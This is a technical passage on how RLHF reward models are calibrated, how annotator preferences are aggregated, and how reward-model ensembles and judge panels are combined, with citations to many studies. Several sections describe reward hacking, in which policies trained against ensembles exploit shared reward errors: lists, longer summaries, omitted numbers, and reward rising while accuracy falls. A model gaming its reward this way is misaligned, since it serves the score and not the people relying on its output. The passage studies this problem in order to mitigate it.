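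Datasets with several annotators per pair allow a stricter test. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a large public reward model from the company Skywork on a dataset in which four people judged each pair and could declare a tie. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being chosen. On pairs that most annotators called ties, the average was still 76%. Because this average always refers to the higher-scored response, it can't fall below 50% and random errors push it up, but small errors would not push it to 76%. The model was overconfident about ties and, if anything, underconfident about clear cases. Its margins were also large on many pairs that divided the annotators.

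How developers process labels also changes the unit. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own Bradley-Terry models on the majority's choice for each pair, the averages were 79% for clear preferences and 66% for ties. When they trained on every annotator's label separately, the averages fell to 67% and 58%. Two developers with the same annotators could therefore get rewards in different units.

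*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) shows more directly that a reward's unit can change while its order stays mostly the same. Shen, Sharma and Qin reversed 30% of the labels in the UltraFeedback training set. The resulting reward models kept between 93% and 95% of their peak accuracy at picking the preferred response, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. The calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models trained on the original labels were overconfident.

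Newer studies mostly check rewards against a benchmark's official answers, not against how often people choose each response. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each question has one correct response out of four. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the link was weaker for maths and for following precise instructions. It is unclear how far these results apply to Bradley-Terry probabilities, because the formula in the paper's appendix divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards without exponentiating them first. This ratio would depend on each model's arbitrary zero.

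*WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3% for a reward model trained with a different method. The researchers got this figure by fitting a formula, σ(a × gap + b), to half of the benchmark's pairs and testing it on the other half. The number a converts the model's points into log odds. This suggests that developers can recover a probability scale if they have enough labelled pairs, but shouldn't assume that a raw gap of 1 means a 73% probability.

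### Reward and attention

Perfect calibration would still not explain why people choose as they do. If they split evenly between two responses, the responses may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by setting the log odds of a choice to

η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after considering everything relevant. The choice sharpness β now represents attention and can vary between comparisons. The term η is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format.

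Suppose there is no default tendency and people choose one response 60% of the time, which gives log odds of about 0.4. The difference in reward could be 0.4 with an attention of 1, or 4 with an attention of 0.1. More labels would give a more precise estimate of the product, 0.4, but not of either factor. A larger network wouldn't help either. Xing proves that, without default tendencies, any set of rewards that agrees with the majority on every pair can explain the choices equally well, given suitable levels of attention. If default tendencies can vary freely, any rewards can explain the choices, even rewards that rank the responses in the reverse order. The problem disappears if we assume that attention is the same for every pair and that there are no default tendencies, because the fitted reward is then β times the true one.

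Uneven attention can also produce the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. But if annotators compare each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B (40 + 88) above A (60 + 60). Bradley-Terry training therefore doesn't guarantee the correct order, which is a weaker requirement than a meaningful unit.

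No set of scores can reproduce these choices. If log odds are differences between scores, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, but here they add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single set of scores generated the votes (p = 0.008). Using scores anyway did very little practical harm, and the result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes combine many people and prompts, so the inconsistencies could have causes other than uneven attention.

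Another dataset shows more directly how much choice sharpness can vary between people. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true difference each time. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The participants' sharpness ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so for the same one-step difference, the least sharp participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the sharpest about 94%. If we fitted a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each participant and added the rewards, the sharpest would have six times as much influence as the least sharp, although both judged the same bars.

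## One reward fitted to people who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward to everyone's pooled choices, even when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 2 units, and the other 40% prefer B by 4. Each person chooses by a logistic rule, so people in the first group choose A with probability σ(2), or 88.1%, and people in the second group choose it with probability σ(−4), or 1.8%. A therefore wins

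0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6%

of comparisons, and the fit gives A a reward about 0.14 higher than B's. But average utility favours B by 0.4, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

The fit averages probabilities and then converts that average into a reward gap, whereas average utility is based on the average of the utility gaps. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a very strong preference affects the fit only slightly more than a fairly strong one. If the second group preferred B by 400 units instead of 4, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons and get the higher reward.

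More data would not help, because if everyone preferred A by 0.14, A would also win 53.6% of comparisons, but average utility would favour A. No method that uses only anonymous choices can distinguish this population from the divided one. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with unlimited data and only two annotators and two responses, any method's estimate of average utility can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

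### Whose units the average uses

The claim that average utility favours B also assumes that both groups' utilities are on the same scale. We measured each group's preference by how consistently the group chooses, so each gap is a difference in quality multiplied by that group's choice sharpness, β. The second group may care twice as much as the first, or it may care equally but choose twice as carefully. In the latter case, its gap is only 2 in the first group's units, and average utility favours A by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Both explanations predict the same choices. B has the higher average only if a point from the second group is worth more than three quarters of a point from the first.

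Recording who made each choice would let developers separate the groups and estimate both gaps, but they still would not know which explanation is right. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) recommends fitting each person's preferences separately and defines social welfare as a weighted sum of the resulting utilities. With equal weights, a more careful annotator counts for more. The paper uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify the sum, but the theorem provides no way to correct this. Most research on pooled preferences likewise treats the average in these units as the right answer.

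### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

With more than two responses, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by Borda score, a response's average share of wins against the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) stated this result for preference training, although the result's central equation goes back to Zermelo.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. It considers a single prompt and assumes we know P(y ≻ z), the share of choices in which y beats z, for every pair of responses. Each response can have any reward, and opponents come from a fixed distribution. A response compared with itself counts as tied.

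1. Let d = r(y) − r(z). The expected loss for this pair is −P(y ≻ z) log σ(d) − P(z ≻ y) log σ(−d). If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss changes at the rate σ(d) − P(y ≻ z), which is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share.
2. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) reduces the total loss, so these differences must average zero over y's opponents. The average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z therefore equals the average of P(y ≻ z), which is y's Borda score.
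3. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every response, and it always increases with t. By step 2, the Borda score of y is f(r(y)). One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Developers often add a small penalty on squared rewards to keep them finite. The penalty adds a term to step 2 that also increases with r(y), so the order stays the same.

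*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single reward can favour a compromise that nobody likes much. Three equally large groups judge a short, a medium and a long summary. The first group gives them utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the second 4, 1 and 0, and the third 0, 1 and 0. The average utility is 1.33 for the short and long summaries and 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so it gets the highest reward. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, follows the same ranking.

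If annotators always choose the response they prefer, each annotator adds to a response's Borda score the share of responses they rank below it, so the size of their utilities has no effect. The fit then no longer assumes that a point of utility is worth the same to everyone, but it does treat moving up one place in a ranking as equally important for everyone. Developers who fit a pooled reward get Borda scoring without choosing it, though some people choose it deliberately for elections.

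Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores and average utility rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions are plausible for careless mistakes but less plausible for political or moral disagreements, where a few responses divide people and most do not.

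### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that include this information, which would take most students a few seconds to read but could determine whether others can afford college.

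Their experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses, and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both halves together, without telling the models which instruction each annotator had followed. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The models scored one safe and one harmful response to each prompt.

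They also trained a model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Conflicting labels should widen this range. A cautious developer can then judge a response by the bottom of its range, here the score it had only a 1% chance of falling below.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
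| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the bottom | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on the pooled labels scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time, far more often than the model trained only on harmlessness. The improvement came from judging responses by the bottom of the range of scores, not from the range itself. Judging this way combines the two criteria differently, much like taking a minimum. This rule suits jailbreaks, where a harmful answer should lose however helpful it is, but it would also penalise a joke that only some people find funny. The experiment tested reward models on prepared responses, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

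The range did help detect the problem. The text of the responses explained an estimated 63% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels, 53% with harmlessness labels and 41% with both. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that a dataset mixes different criteria, even if nobody recorded them.

### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score depends on a response's opponents, so adding opponents can change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups:

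| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of choices. But response 1 beats response 3 57.5% of the time, while response 2 does so only 52.0% of the time. If response 3 makes up 2% of the opponents and the other two are equally common, response 2 gets the higher reward. If the share of response 3 rises to 4%, response 1 gets the higher reward. Adding a second copy of response 3 could cause this switch without any change in people's preferences or in responses 1 and 2.

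Choice sharpness can also reverse the order, even when the average utilities stay the same. If the three responses are equally common, response 1 comes first, but if everyone's choices become half as sharp, response 2 comes first.

Shirali and colleagues found similar effects in a survey of 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated the utility of each answer for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda score when each answer was compared equally often with every other. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an opponent gave a different answer the highest Borda score. The respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone, so the survey shows only that realistic patterns of opinion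 can produce these reversals.

Near-duplicates are common in preference training because language models often express the same answer in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Two near-duplicates then split roughly the weight that either would have had alone. They prove that, with this weighting, adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the fitted rewards. In a test on one prompt, with language models as annotators, near-duplicates affected the standard fit much more than the weighted one.

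The proof assumes that people value nearby responses similarly. This could fail if adding the word "not" reverses an answer's meaning but barely changes its position in the space. The weights also make a response's influence depend on how much of the space surrounds it, which needn't reflect how much people care about that region.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers response y to response z, an unrestricted fit, which sets each response's reward separately, ranks y higher. Anyone who ranks y above z also ranks y above everything that z beats, so y has the higher Borda score. But real reward models use the same parameters to determine every reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that sharing parameters can reverse a unanimous preference when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry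 loss and a wide class of others.

In this version of their example, each response has two features. Two thirds of annotators score a response by adding its features, and the rest want the first feature to be as low as possible. Annotators always choose the response they prefer.

| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
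| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

The data also include near-copies of A and B whose first feature is lower by 0.01. Every annotator compares every pair. The best-fitting weights are about 0.46 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second. Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the fitted reward ranks C higher.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why. Annotators disagree about A, B and C, so large reward gaps between them increase the loss, which limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, minimizing the loss mainly means fitting pairs that differ a lot. C and C′ are so similar that their pair contributes a loss of about 0.69 whichever is ranked higher, so correcting their order would barely reduce the loss.

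The mistake on this pair is tiny, but the same weights apply to responses that nobody compared. A response with features (−1, 2) would get a reward 0.41 lower than C's, although every annotator would prefer it to C by a full point.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists for some more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. However, they fix the model's size first and then construct responses to defeat it. Their example for polynomials of degree 10 needs 112 carefully placed responses. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that large reward models often make this mistake on ordinary data.

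Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity is more relevant when the evaluators are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are thousands of people, who may rarely all agree. With those two principles, a response could be both more helpful and less harmful than another and still get a lower reward.

One remedy is to change the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum of features respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Another remedy is to change the fitting method. Ge and colleagues consider only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference, then choose among them by how many majority contests each response wins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026)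 uses linear programming to find rewards that respect unanimity and rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

Richer features also can't make one reward fit every pattern of choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two thirds of the time. If the features can't distinguish y₁ from y₃, the model must predict an even split between them. If they can, the choices still form a cycle, which no set of rewards can reproduce. In the paper's experiments, the overall fit was often best with an intermediate number of features. Extra features can't worsen the best possible fit, because a reward doesn't have to depend on them, so this result presumably comes from how the researchers trained the rewards or how much data they had.

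### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the order of average utilities from the same anonymous choices. Their sign estimator selects the reward that ranks the chosen response first in as many comparisons as possible. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it penalizes every mistake equally, however large the difference in reward between the two responses.

The method assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For every group whose preference for A over B is stronger than average, there is an equally large group whose preference is weaker by the same amount. If A and B have equal average utility, these groups cancel out and people choose each response half the time. If A has higher average utility, every group is more likely to choose A than in the balanced case, so A wins a majority. The majority therefore favours the response with higher average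 utility in every pair, and the reward that matches the most choices ranks the responses correctly.

The 60/40 example violates the symmetry assumption because 60% of people have a gap 2.4 above the average of −0.4, while 40% have a gap 3.6 below it. The sign estimator selects A, the majority's preference, just as the standard fit does. The impossibility result still applies to the sign estimator, which helps only where the symmetry assumption is approximately true.

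When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method recovers the relative weights but not their overall scale. This is enough to rank responses, but a developer must still choose the reward's unit when setting the KL penalty. The proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. Finding the exact solution can be computationally infeasible, so the researchers replaced the count of mistakes with a smooth approximation.

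The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over another for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a set of feature weights to each person and treated the average of these weights as the truth. The standard fit's weights pointed 63° away from that average, compared with 41° for the sign estimator's. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs on which the fitted reward disagreed with average utility from about 12% to 8%. It did better than a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into groups, even though the simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

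These are substantial gains, but the benchmark has the same problem as the average in the 60/40 example. Each simulated person's utilities came from choice probabilities assigned by GPT-4o-mini, so people with more decisive choices counted for more in the "true" average. Aouad and colleagues criticise the standard fit for giving confident users too little weight, but they are wrong to conclude that the most confident users have no influence in the limit. The weight on a user's utilities shrinks only about as fast as the utilities grow, so the user's influence levels off instead of disappearing. Whether this cap on influence is a flaw depends on whether those users are confident because they care more or because they choose more carefully.

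## Combining several reward models

Every reward model overrates some responses, and a language model trained to score well learns to produce them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Developers often respond by training several reward models, known as an ensemble, in the hope that they make different mistakes. A response that exploits one model's error should then get ordinary scores from the others.

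The developer still needs a single number for each response. The usual options are the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, such as the variance of the models' scores. The minimum and the penalized mean are cautious because they lower the combined score of a response that only some of the models score highly.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose model 1 gives response A a 2 and response B a 0, while model 2 gives them 1 and 2. The table shows which response wins, with the combined scores in brackets, before and after we add 5 to both of model 1's scores or triple both of model 2's. Adding 5 doesn't change model 1's training loss, which depends only on the gap between two responses to the same prompt.

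| Rule | Original scores | Model 1 plus 5 | Model 2 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A (1.5 to 1) | A (4 to 3.5) | B (3 to 2.5) |
| Minimum | A (1 to 0) | B (2 to 1) | A (2 to 0) |
| Mean minus variance | A (1.25 to 0) | B (1.25 to −5) | A (2.25 to −6) |

Adding 5 changes which response the minimum selects because model 1's scores are now higher than model 2's for both responses, so the selection depends only on model 2's scores. The ensemble then gives no protection against model 2's errors. Since each prompt can have its own offset, the selection on the next prompt might depend only on model 1's scores.

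The median has the same weakness. If a third model gives both responses 0, A has the higher median (1 against 0), but adding 5 to model 1's scores gives B the higher median (2 against 1).

An offset can do more damage to a variance penalty. If the two models' scores are r₁ and r₂, their variance is (r₁ − r₂)²/4. Adding 5 to r₁ increases this by 2.5(r₁ − r₂) plus a constant. Subtracting that increase from the mean changes the weight on r₁ from ½ to −2 and on r₂ from ½ to 3. The combined score therefore tends to fall when model 1 gives a response a higher score.

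Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change how the mean ranks the responses, but rescaling those scores can, so averaging requires comparable units. In the example, B wins whenever a point from model 2 counts for more than two points from model 1.

A variance penalty also depends on the size of the unit, even if all the models share it. Suppose two models give response C scores of 3 and 1, and both give response D a 1. The mean minus the variance is 1 for both responses. Halving every score puts C ahead, and doubling every score puts D ahead, because doubling the scores quadruples their variance. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, but not the one with offsets. With only two models, the mean minus the standard deviation equals the lower score.

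### How much identically trained models differ

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. They then measured how much the models' scores varied on four public test sets. If the models differed only by offsets, they would agree exactly on the gap between the accepted and the rejected response to each prompt. The revised version of an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), gives these averages, for rewards on a scale from 1 to 20:

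| Test set | Variance of the accepted response's score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The gaps vary, so the models don't differ by offsets alone. The 2025 paper concludes that they learned different preferences, but the table suggests that offsets cause most of the variation. If each model's errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the gap would be twice that of a single score, or between 8 and 11. The actual variances are 1% to 28% of that. Different units could explain some of the remaining variation, because one model's gaps can be twice as large as another's even if both rank every response the same way.

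The ten models were ten output layers on one shared, frozen network. The output layers started out different, and training on score gaps does little to remove a difference that shifts both responses' scores equally. This may be why the offsets were so large. Fully separate networks might disagree more about the gaps.

The revised paper also tested a variance penalty in training, using a different ensemble of twenty output layers. When the language model Qwen2.5-7B had the most freedom to move away from the reference policy, it had an estimated 64% chance of ending up worse than that policy, according to a separate reward model. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from each reward reduced this only to 62%. Subtracting a weighted average of the prompt's rewards from each reward, then dividing by the variance, reduced it to 5%. Subtracting the average removes offsets from the reward, but the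 method still computes the variance from the raw scores, so it treats differences in offsets as uncertainty.

### Giving the models a common zero

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google identified the problem with offsets in *Helping or Herding?*, and their solution was the penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards. It adds

0.01 × [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

to the loss for each pair. If A and B formed a training pair and the penalty centred their rewards completely, model 1 would give them 1 and −1, and model 2 would give them −½ and ½. The minimum would then choose A (−½ against −1), whatever the original offsets were.

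The penalty restricts the sum of two rewards but not the gap between them, so it doesn't fix the unit. If we triple model 2's centred scores, taking the minimum selects B (−1 against −1½). Tripling the uncentred scores didn't change the choice. Centring defines each model's levels as distances from a midpoint, so comparing levels now requires comparable units too.

In the experiments, the models in each ensemble had the same architecture and training data, so their units were probably similar. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Each ensemble combined five reward models, either from different pretraining runs or from the same one.

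All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed in which of many responses they scored highest. At the largest size, two models from different pretraining runs gave the same summary out of 16 the highest score only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models from the same run.

The next table shows how often a larger reward model trained on the same data scored the chosen response above one from the language model before alignment. The reward models that made the choices had three billion parameters and chose from 64 summaries of Reddit posts or 32 replies from a helpful assistant.

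| Reward | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean, same pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean, different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median, different runs | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum, different runs | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation, different runs | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Every ensemble in the table beat the average single model. For summaries, using models from different pretraining runs raised the mean's success rate by 2.7 points, more than the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst rules. For helpful replies, the choice of rule mattered more (2.4 points against 1.1). The mean did best here, although the minimum and the standard deviation penalty were slightly ahead of it for summaries when the reward models were small. Because the researchers had centred every model's rewards, these results don't show how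 badly the minimum would do with uncontrolled offsets.

Ensembles also allowed more reinforcement learning before reward hacking began. With medium-sized reward models, reducing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered average summary quality from 1.51 to 1.43 when training used a single reward model, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 when training used the mean of five models from different pretraining runs. With the smallest reward models, the same reduction lowered quality even with the ensemble. These figures come from the larger reward model, which may share some of the ensemble's errors. When the researchers used a general language model as the judge instead, ensembles still scored higher than single reward models, but the judge detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model had.

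### Errors that all the models share

Some reward hacks received high scores from every model in the ensemble. About 8% of the helpful replies in the training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models had learned similar preferences from their data and extended them in the same way to unusual responses, and taking the minimum score doesn't correct an error that every model makes, such as overrating lists.

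*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates each model's score into the response's true quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that depends on the response. The offsets cancel when a developer compares the mean scores of responses to the same prompt, but they increase the measured disagreement between models. A developer who uses disagreement to find difficult prompts may therefore select prompts on which the models merely have different offsets.

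Low disagreement can also mislead. If five models all give long answers two extra points, long answers may be two points better, or all five models may overrate them by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as checked answers or human judgments, can show which is true.

When errors are correlated, additional models also help less. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

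J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another reward model, though, and any mistake by that model would look like an error shared by all four, so the true figure could be higher.

Another comparison of the rules used maths problems, whose answers can be checked. Five automated evaluators scored a small language model's 32 attempts at each of 120 problems. At least one attempt was correct for 44 of the problems. The mean score selected a correct attempt for 12 of these, the minimum score for 13, a score with a penalty for disagreement for 13, and the best single evaluator for 9. No rule was reliably better than the mean, but with so few successes the test could have missed a moderate difference.

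*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging reward models can help. If a reward is close enough to the true reward on the reference policy's responses, improving it also improves the true reward. Averaging brings the models closer to the true reward as their separate errors cancel, but the errors they share remain.

Even when reward models share a common scale, a higher average score doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on maths problems, using four language models as evaluators. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution, so all four scores were logarithms of probabilities and had no arbitrary offsets. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising.

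### Combining different qualities

The ensembles so far combine models that estimate the same thing. Developers also combine models that measure different qualities or learned from different kinds of data, and these are less likely to share a unit. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged a Bradley-Terry reward with a score from a model trained on ratings of several attributes. The average was worse at selecting the best of n responses than the Bradley-Terry reward alone. They attribute this to the second model's weakness. But the average also added log odds to rating points, and whichever score varied more between responses had more influence.

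Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use probabilities to put different qualities on a common scale. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, y_ref. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), and they use its logarithm as the new reward:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

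The logarithm follows from the formula for KL-penalised training. If λ is 1, training multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(u), which is the probability that the response is good. Dividing by the total gives the distribution we would get by sampling from the reference policy and keeping only good responses.

If we add the transformed rewards for two qualities, the exponential of their sum is the product of two probabilities. This product equals the probability that the response is good in both respects if the two judgments are independent for any given response. Without that assumption, if each probability is 50%, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

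Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards, measured from the reference responses, both sum to 4.4. The sum of the transformed rewards is higher for the first response, because it has an 81% chance of being both helpful and harmless enough, compared with 45% for the second. Once a response is well above the reference, further improvement adds little to its transformed reward. Raising its chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the trained model about ten times as likely to produce it under the raw reward, but only 1% more likely under the transformed one.

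The reference response is necessary because the log-sigmoid is nonlinear, so an offset in one model's scores no longer cancels. If we apply log σ to the scores in the first example, A wins with −0.44 against −0.82. After we add 5 to model 1's scores, B wins with −0.13 against −0.31. Subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt removes the 5 before the transformation. In an experiment on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for KL-penalised training predicts. Using the log-sigmoid with the same zero point for all prompts gave worse results than raw rewards.

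The method still depends on each reward's unit. If the gaps between a reward model's scores are three times too large, a 90% chance of beating the reference becomes 99.9%. The choice of reference also affects how much each quality counts, because a quality stops mattering sooner when its reference is easier to beat. Wang and colleagues used the median of the starting model's responses as the reference for both qualities when selecting the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because giving helpfulness extra weight had worked best with raw rewards.

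They tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. For comparison, they tried nine weighted sums of the raw rewards and reported the best. A response counted as a success if larger reward models scored it above the starting model's median for both qualities. The transformed sum had a higher success rate at every distance from the reference policy, including short distances at which there was little reward hacking. The raw sums more often produced responses that did well on one quality and badly on the other. The method and the measure of success both favour balanced responses, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether developers should accept a large gain in helpfulness for a small loss in harmlessness.

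### Letting the models vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing scores between models. Each reward model in the ensemble has a weight and votes for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair, the weighted share of votes for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, models with a total weight of 60% should vote for A. Adding a constant to a model's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change its vote.

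An ensemble with one model per annotator would be perfectly calibrated but impractically large. A small random sample of annotators is nearly as good. If p is the share who prefer A, the vote share in a sample of k has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error is at most ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally infeasible in general, even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time, training each to correct the ensemble's remaining errors.

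They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair. On new prompts, two to four models were usually enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that casts all its votes for one response in each pair. This is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley-Terry reward can also represent a 60–40 split, with a reward gap of about 0.4. An ensemble has a clearer advantage in representing preference cycles, which no single reward can do.

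An ensemble can match how annotators split on every pair of responses and still be wrong about how many of them like each response best. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses ABC and the other half rank them CBA. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But B is nobody's first choice in the first population and the first choice of a third of annotators in the second. An ensemble calibrated to the pairwise votes may represent either population.

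The votes also don't produce a single best response. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model on each reward, then showing users several answers, letting them choose a model, or picking a model at random according to the weights. Since each language model learns from only one reward, nobody has to compare units between rewards, although the size of the gaps between a reward's scores still affects how far its model moves from the reference policy. However, strength of preference has no effect on the weights. If 40% of people prefer B, the models that favour B get 40% of the weight, however much those people care.

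## Averaging the scores of language-model judges

A reward model has to learn from human choices before it can score anything, but a developer can turn almost any language model into a judge by writing a prompt. The prompt contains a question, a response, the scoring criteria and a scale such as 1 to 10. The judge replies with a number.

To produce that number, the judge assigns a probability to each next word or digit, and the software usually draws one at random. If a judge puts 30% on 7, 50% on 8 and 20% on 9, it may return any of the three. The software can instead take the most probable number, 8, or average the numbers by their probabilities, which gives 7.9. The average uses more information and doesn't change from run to run, but it assumes the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

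A panel combines the scores of several judges, usually by averaging them. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues asked ten language models to score each summary with a whole number from 1 to 5. In their simplest panel, each summary's score was the mean of the ten.

### Two judges and three responses

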